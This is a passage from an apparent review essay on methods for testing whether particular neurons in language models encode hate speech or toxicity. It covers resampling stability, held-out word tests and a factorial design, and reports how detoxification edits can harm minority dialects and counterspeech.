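### Would another sample give the same neurons?

Resampling can reveal whether a neuron's rank depends on a handful of posts. In the bootstrap, the researcher draws posts at random from the original set, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the new set is as large as the original. Some posts appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. Repeating the search on many such sets shows which results depend on particular posts.

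*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses the bootstrap to find which concept best describes a neuron. The method picks the best-matching concept in each of 100 resampled datasets, then collects the most frequent concepts until they cover at least 95 of the runs. If 60 runs chose "slurs", 36 "swearing" and 4 "hate speech", the result would be the pair "slurs" and "swearing", which shows uncertainty that reporting "slurs" alone would hide.

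The method comes with a guarantee. The right concept can be missing from the result only if five runs or fewer chose it, which is very unlikely if each run has a good chance of choosing it. This depends on two assumptions. The right concept must be among the candidates, and it must match the neuron better than every other candidate by some margin Δ. If each candidate applies to half of the posts and AUROC is the measure of similarity, the paper's bounds imply that a single run goes wrong with a probability of at most

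p = 2Ce^(−nΔ²/8)

where C is the number of candidates and n the number of posts. With 20 candidates and 2,000 posts, a margin of 0.2 gives p = 0.002. A margin of 0.1 gives a value above 1, which guarantees nothing.

Both assumptions are doubtful for hate speech. "Hate speech" and "slurs" will often match a neuron about equally well, so the margin may be tiny. And a researcher who never thought of "sports" as a candidate can't discover that a neuron responds to baseball. The calculation also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all draw on one data set. Any skew in that data set affects every run, so the wrong concept can win all 100. Yan and colleagues tested the method only on image models.

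To test hate neurons, one could reverse the procedure, repeating the search on each resampled set and counting how often each neuron reaches the top 100. The procedure's original guarantee no longer applies, because there may not be a single correct neuron. A reasonable threshold for passing is to reach the top 100 in 95 of 100 runs.

### A five-step protocol

The study of hallucination neurons described earlier proposes five checks, including resampling, for any claim that a small set of neurons is behind a behaviour. The table shows the study's results for Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions. The fourth check covers only trivia questions.

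| Check | Cause for concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | More than 30% of the chosen neurons have a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron outside the set | 19 of 22 neurons (86%) |
| Resampling | Average Jaccard overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Change of penalty | A probe that spreads its weights finds fewer than half of the same neurons | 0% to 25% |
| Control neurons | Random neurons from the same layers have as much effect | Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, or to 48.2% with random neurons |
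| New data | Overlap at or near zero | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 |

The neurons predicted hallucinations well in two of the three data sets, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.97, but failed the first three checks in every data set. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* concludes that the probe picked representatives from clusters of neurons that fire together, so other neurons carry the signal too. The correlation check matters less for a method like AURA, which doesn't have to choose between correlated neurons.

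The study's version of the fourth check is the weakest. Its significance test compared switching the chosen neurons off with leaving them on. Switching them off caused a 2.4-point drop, but switching off random neurons caused a 1.4-point drop. The test didn't check whether the 1-point difference could be luck, which would require many random sets matched by layer. The chosen neurons pass if they have a larger effect than 99 of 100 such sets.

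The pass marks are rules of thumb, as the researchers acknowledge. They recommend at least five resamples and used five, which gives only a rough estimate of stability. But the protocol takes little compute, and it separates the claim that some neurons predict a behaviour from the stronger claim that the behaviour is located in them.

### Words that the search never used

A researcher who searches with a word list can easily avoid the circularity described in the last section by holding back part of the list for the test. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) did this for toxicity in Mistral-7B in *Head Pursuit*, although they looked for attention heads instead of neurons. An attention layer contains many heads, each of which brings in its own selection of information from earlier tokens.

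They had another language model extract toxic words from Mistral's answers, and they split the list into two parts. They used the first part to rank Mistral's attention heads by how much of each head's output they could rebuild from Mistral's stored vectors for those words. They then reversed the sign of the top heads' output and counted how often Mistral wrote toxic words from the second part. They also ran a toxicity classifier on the answers. The table gives each count as a fraction of its value before the change, for two collections of prompts. The last column shows the median for random heads from the same layers.

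| Prompts | Heads reversed | Texts the classifier flagged | Held-out toxic words | Held-out words, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicityPrompts | 8 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 32 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 1.21 |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | 8 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | 16 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
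| Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity | 32 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 1.02 |

In five of the six cases the held-out words became rarer, which supports the researchers' view that their method can reach a broader area of meaning from an incomplete list. The exception is the first row, where eight heads were reversed. The classifier flagged 17% fewer texts, but the held-out words were as common as before, which the classifier's result alone would not have shown. Perhaps these heads mostly promoted the words used to select them, in which case reversing them would reduce the number of flagged texts without making the held-out words rarer.

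The held-out words were extracted from the same answers in the same way as the others, so they are probably much the same kind of word. A stricter test for hate speech would be to select neurons using slurs against religious groups and test them on slurs against ethnic groups, keeping all spellings and plurals of a word on the same side of the split. Counting neutral names for the same groups would also help. The neurons pass if the held-out slurs become about as rare as the slurs used in the search while the neutral names stay as common as before. If the names become rarer too, the neurons may only promote talk about those groups.

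Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy word list can bias which attention heads the method selects. When they used a list of sentiment words for Gemma 3, for example, they had to restrict it to single-token words because the method otherwise selected heads that specialise in writing individual letters. Slurs that the tokenizer splits into several tokens could cause the same problem.

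### Crossing lists, corpora and negative examples

Each of these tests examines a single search. To measure how much the result depends on their choices, researchers have to repeat the search with different ones, preferably in every combination, because the choice of word list may matter little on one platform but a lot on another.

A manageable version would use GPT-2 Large and three options for each of three choices:

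- **Word list**, used to pick the hateful posts: slurs, swear words or group names
- **Corpus**: posts from Twitter, Reddit or Gab
- **Negative examples**: random harmless posts, rude harmless posts, or harmless posts that name the same groups

This makes 27 searches, each with 500 hateful and 500 harmless posts from the same corpus. With this many posts, the best of the neurons that can't tell the two apart would still score about 0.58 by chance. Splitting each corpus in half before applying the lists allows every search to run twice on separate posts, for 54 searches in all. Every search must use the same number of posts, so the scarcest kind of post limits them all, and friendly posts about minorities may be scarce on Gab.

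Everything else should stay fixed, including the scoring rule (AUROC), the cutoff (the top 100 neurons), the point where the researcher measures activations (the end of the post), the mix of target groups and the distribution of post lengths. One team should also relabel all the posts using a single definition of hate speech. Otherwise a difference between Twitter and Gab might only reflect different instructions to annotators.

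The design takes little computing, because it needs at most 18,000 posts and the model has to process each one only once. Storing one activation per neuron and post takes less than 7 gigabytes at two bytes each, and all the searches and shuffles can reuse the stored activations. A second scoring rule could reuse them too, so adding one as a fourth choice would take little extra computing.

Analysis of variance can then divide up the variation in a neuron's score. Take a swearing neuron that either fires at a fixed strength or doesn't fire, on a single corpus. It fires on all hateful posts chosen with swear words, 60% of those chosen with slurs, 10% of random harmless posts and 80% of rude ones. The formula from the section on examples gives these AUROCs:

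| Hateful posts chosen with | Random harmless posts | Rude harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Swear words | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Slurs | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The average score is 0.675. The two rows average 0.775 and 0.575, so the word list moves the score 0.10 above or below that average. The two columns average 0.85 and 0.50, so the negative examples move it 0.175 either way. Squaring these gives 0.010 and 0.031, which add up to the total variance of 0.041. The word list therefore accounts for about 25% of the variation and the negative examples for about 75%.

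The calculation works the same way with all three choices, but the parts may not add up to the total. The remainder comes from sampling and from combinations of choices, such as a word list that affects scores only on Gab. The difference between the two halves of each corpus shows how much is due to sampling. The researcher should pick the neurons using one half and calculate their variance on the other, because neurons chosen for high scores tend to score lower on new posts even when nothing else changes.

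Shares of variance describe scores, not which neurons are in the top 100, so the researcher should also compare the sets of neurons found by pairs of searches that differ in only one choice. There are 27 such pairs for each choice. The two searches in a pair should use different halves of the corpus, because shared posts would raise the overlap between the sets. Suppose the average Jaccard overlap is 0.60 when only the half changes, 0.45 when the word list also changes, 0.30 when the corpus changes instead of the word list, and 0.10 when the negative examples change instead. The negative examples would then matter most, and even searches that differ only in the half would have an overlap well below 1. These overlaps can't be turned into percentages of a total, but they are easy to compare with each other and with the overlap expected by chance.

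A neuron would be a good candidate if it beat the shuffled scores in all 27 searches and reached the top 100 in most of them. The researcher should then test it on the HateCheck contrasts and the held-out words. These rules should be fixed before the researcher looks at the results. The researcher should also publish the full word lists, the number of posts behind each search and every neuron's score in all 54. If no neuron passes, the breakdown of the variation is still a result, since it shows which choice the earlier findings probably depended on.

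Three options for each choice, such as three corpora, are too few to reliably predict the result with a fourth. Leaving out one corpus at a time gives a rough idea. The researcher selects neurons using Twitter and Reddit, tests them on Gab, and then repeats the process with each of the other two corpora left out. If the selected neurons pass on the two corpora used to choose them but fail on the third every time, they are probably responding to something about the platforms.

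## What goes wrong when such findings are over-interpreted?

Even if a set of hate neurons passes all of these tests, the finding has been shown only for one model and the kinds of text that the researcher tried. Separate evidence is needed to extend it to hate speech in general, to other languages or to the models behind commercial products, and to conclude from a drop in toxicity that a model has lost the concept. That evidence is often missing and sometimes contradicts the broader claim.

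### From one corpus to hate speech in general

A feature's description, like the apparent meaning of a BERT neuron, can be wrong for a new kind of text. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) ran hospital discharge summaries through two Gemma-2 models and compared what the sparse autoencoder features fired on with their descriptions on Neuronpedia. A feature described as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" fired on heart valve replacements. Another, supposedly about highway development, fired on words such as "bypass" in notes about blood vessels. The descriptions didn't fit medical text, though they weren't absurd, since the features may respond to replacements and bypasses of any kind.

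A neuron's accuracy, like its description, can change with the posts used to test it. Suppose a neuron fires on 95% of hateful posts that contain a slur and 5% of those that don't. On a forum where 90% of hateful posts contain a slur, it detects 86% of them. On a platform that removes most slurs automatically, perhaps only 10% of the remaining hateful posts contain one, and the same neuron detects 14%.

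### From English to other languages

Findings about toxicity carry over between languages to some extent. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that neurons linked to toxicity fire in many languages, and that changing their activations lowered average toxicity across 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) compared toxicity features found separately in each language. The overlap was highest between related languages, especially European ones, and much lower between distant ones, but it was large enough for features found in English to be of some use in other languages.

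An average over many languages can hide a failure in one of them. If toxicity stayed at 0.175 in one of the 17 languages and fell to 0.023 in each of the others, the average would still be 0.032.

Translated test data can also make languages look more alike than they are. Basu and colleagues tested their method in Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Arabic as well, apparently using translations of the same English questions. Abuse that depends on local usage, like the Indian use of "peaceful" as a slur against Muslims, is unlikely to appear in a data set made this way.

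### From small open models to deployed ones

Researchers need a model's weights to study its neurons, so most use small open models. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish whether steering would work in larger chat models. A commercial product may also add training, filters and hidden instructions, which a study of the model alone can't account for.

Even models of about the same size can need different edits. In *Race, Ethnicity and Their Implication on Bias in Large Language Models*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) asked three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to guess a patient's race from a sentence in a clinical note. The sentences gave only indirect cues, such as the patient's language or country of origin. Llama 3.1 labelled 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Mistral mislabelled only 20 white patients, 16 of them as Black. An edit that suppressed neurons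 for Asian identity would target Llama's main error but not Mistral's. Hu and colleagues conclude that each model needs its own search for the relevant neurons.

### From a lower score to a missing concept

Steering made the chat version of Gemma produce less toxic text, and Goyal and colleagues checked whether it had also removed the model's knowledge of toxic language. They asked the model about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful. They read the answers themselves and found that the steered model answered much as the original did, except that some offensive words came out censored or garbled. They count keeping this knowledge as a success, because they think erasing it could create safety risks.

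A model can also improve on one test and get worse on another. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B with and without alignment, the further training that teaches a model to be helpful and avoid harm. When the researchers asked directly whether "black" goes with negative words, guilt or weapons, alignment lowered the share of biased answers from 49.6% to 8.1%. When they asked the model to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", alignment raised the share from 64.1% to 91.4% (chance would give 50%).

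Sun and colleagues conclude that alignment increased implicit racial bias, but their choice of words makes the result hard to interpret. Adding a cue that "black" and "white" were colours left the measured bias almost unchanged, at 93.6%. Using names that suggest a person's race, such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", lowered it to 38.5%. The aligned model may therefore have been matching the colour black with guns and guilt.

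The researchers agree that the aligned model reads the words as colours, and argue that this keeps its safeguards from activating. In a smaller Llama model, they replaced the internal states for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt about race, and biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. The drop fits their explanation, but it could also have happened because the change made the test less about colours. Either way, the low score on direct questions was a poor predictor of the model's answers to indirect ones.

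### What an edit to race neurons left behind

Hu and colleagues also tried to correct the errors they had found. They trained probes to predict race, searched the last four layers for neurons whose value vectors matched a probe, and kept those whose most promoted words clearly fitted the group. The neurons found using notes that stated race explicitly promoted words such as "Asian", while those found using notes with indirect cues promoted the names of countries, cities and languages. To suppress a neuron, they multiplied its activation by −5 if it was positive and by 5 if it was negative, so the result was always negative and strongly suppressed the words that the neuron's value vector promoted.

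Suppressing the neurons for explicit terms eliminated each model's most common error. The new answer was correct for every affected patient in Qwen, about 80% in Llama and 75% in Mistral. Stronger suppression made the answers less reliable. Suppressing the neurons for indirect cues left some of the original errors, and the researchers suggest that other parts of the network may have supplied the same cues. They describe the remaining effects as substantial and stress that the edit didn't erase the models' racial knowledge.

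Even the successful edit is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers report its effect only on patients the model had misclassified, and the most common error involved just 27 patients in Qwen and 16 in Mistral. An edit that pushes against the word "Asian" will discourage that answer whether it is right or wrong. To show that bias had fallen, the researchers would also need to show that the model still labelled Asian patients correctly.

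The edit removed an error from one task, but this didn't prove the model was safe, because the associations behind the error remained and could affect another task. A hospital that used the edited model to predict which patients might become violent would have no evidence that race had stopped influencing the predictions. The result also depended on which neurons the search had found. If a team had found only the neurons for indirect cues, part of the problem would have remained even on the original task.

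Ahsan and Wallace show how much the choice of task can matter. When they asked the smaller Gemma model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. Ablating a feature for Black identity cut this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes cut it only to 64%. On more realistic tasks with clinical notes, ablation didn't reliably reduce bias. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) also reports a large gap between the usual tests of bias reduction and real-world performance, but still recommends working on internal representations rather than relying on prompts alone.

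### Who pays when an edit follows words

The most direct evidence on the side effects of detoxification comes from a 2021 paper by Xu, Pathak and colleagues, *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. It tested four ways of making GPT-2 Medium less toxic, none of which edited individual neurons. One trained the model further on harmless text, two steered it while it wrote, and one generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on labels from a Jigsaw data set, and such labels tend to mark harmless African American English as toxic.

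Xu and colleagues found that one steering method multiplied perplexity on harmless tweets by 2.1 when they were in white-aligned English and by 4.3 when they mentioned minority identities. Stronger detoxification also widened the gap between dialects. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on equivalent tweets in white-aligned English. With the other steering method at its strongest, it was almost 400 times as high. That is an extreme setting, but crowdworkers who compared continuations of 100 half-finished tweets saw the same pattern at ordinary strengths. The detoxified models lost more quality, and above all strayed further from the topic, when the tweet was in African American English.

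Speakers of the dialect would then have to switch to another one to get a useful answer. Users can also lose access to whole subjects. Xu and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

No published study seems to have repeated these tests after an edit to hate neurons. AURA also selects its neurons with Jigsaw comments, so it could inherit the same bias. The usual checks might miss this, because a model can keep its scores on Wikipedia text and school-style questions while getting worse at African American English. Automatic fluency ratings can also miss problems. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which steers sparse autoencoder features in several layers, includes examples where toxicity fell but the text became flatter, less coherent or less closely related to the original continuation. Its fluency ratings cover grammar, phrasing and readability, so a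 fluent continuation that goes off topic could still get the top score.

People who answer hate speech also risk having their replies censored, because they often quote it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers on hateful statements and on expert replies that repeat some of the statements' words.

| Classifier | Replies wrongly flagged as hate | Hateful statements flagged |
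|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 22% |
| Perspective API, "identity attack" score | 21% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 80% |

The first classifier flagged replies opposing hate about as often as the hate itself. The margins of error are up to ten percentage points, and newer models may well do better. But the cause, mistaking quoted words for real uses, is relevant to neurons. Across replies to hate and misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of those it had mistaken for real uses of the harmful words, and 5% of those it had correctly recognised as quoting them. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced the errors. When a platform removes replies that oppose hate, it silences the people who wrote them, some of whom belong to the group under attack.

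A neuron that fires on slurs in every context could cause similar errors inside a language model. Goyal and colleagues' steered model censored some offensive words in its explanations, which they call the ideal outcome. A content moderator might disagree if they need to know exactly which word a post contained.

### When an edit is useful anyway

An edit can be worth making even if nobody knows what the edited neurons encode, provided someone measures its effects on the people and texts concerned. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) is a good example, although it edits a direction in the internal state rather than single neurons. The study tested six chat models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and all six assigned lower perplexity to continuations in Standard American English, even when the tweet began in African American English.

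To counter this, the researchers averaged the difference between the models' internal states for African American English and Standard American English versions of 7,000 tweets, then added a multiple of this average in four layers. On 2,000 other pairs, the models chose the African American English continuation after a matching context 18 to 24 percentage points more often, raising the rate to between 50% and 66%. Their choices after Standard American English changed by at most 3 points. Three native speakers, who didn't know which text came from the steered model, judged the steered text the better match for the dialect in 73% of comparisons and the original model's text in 10%.

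The evidence has weaknesses. The three speakers belonged to the research team. Perplexity on Standard American English rose by 19% in one model, but by less than 5% in the others. The unedited Gemma 3 matched the dialect 63% of the time in the study's first test and 43% in the steering test, a larger difference than steering made. Still, the researchers measured the right things. They used real tweets in the dialect, asked people who speak it, and checked the effect on everyone else, so their result doesn't depend on being right about what the direction encodes.

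The same defence applies to an edit meant to reduce abusive output. A developer would have to show that the edit reduces such output in the model people will use, and that the model still handles minority dialects, friendly mentions of minorities, counterspeech and news reports properly. If both are true, it hardly matters whether the edited neurons respond to hatred, slurs or anger.

Turning down a neuron that fires only on slurs could spare readers those slurs, but an auditor who relied on the neuron to count hateful texts would miss those that contain no slurs. If a model wrote 100 hateful texts and only 40 contained slurs, the auditor would miss the other 60.

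Basu and colleagues' method uses its aggression neurons to determine when to intervene. The researchers call its fixed refusal "a guaranteed safety floor", but hateful text that doesn't activate those neurons would never trigger it.

Features can still help an auditor find a fault. Ahsan and Wallace's feature for Black identity also fired on mentions of cocaine and incarceration. Strengthening it raised the share of patients judged likely to become belligerent by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race. These results are good evidence of a harmful association. Failing to find such a feature would be much weaker evidence that a model has no such association, because the search may have missed the feature.

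A useful edit does not show that a model understands hate speech. A model that writes fewer slurs after the edit may be no better than before at telling a polite attack on a religious group from a friendly remark about it.
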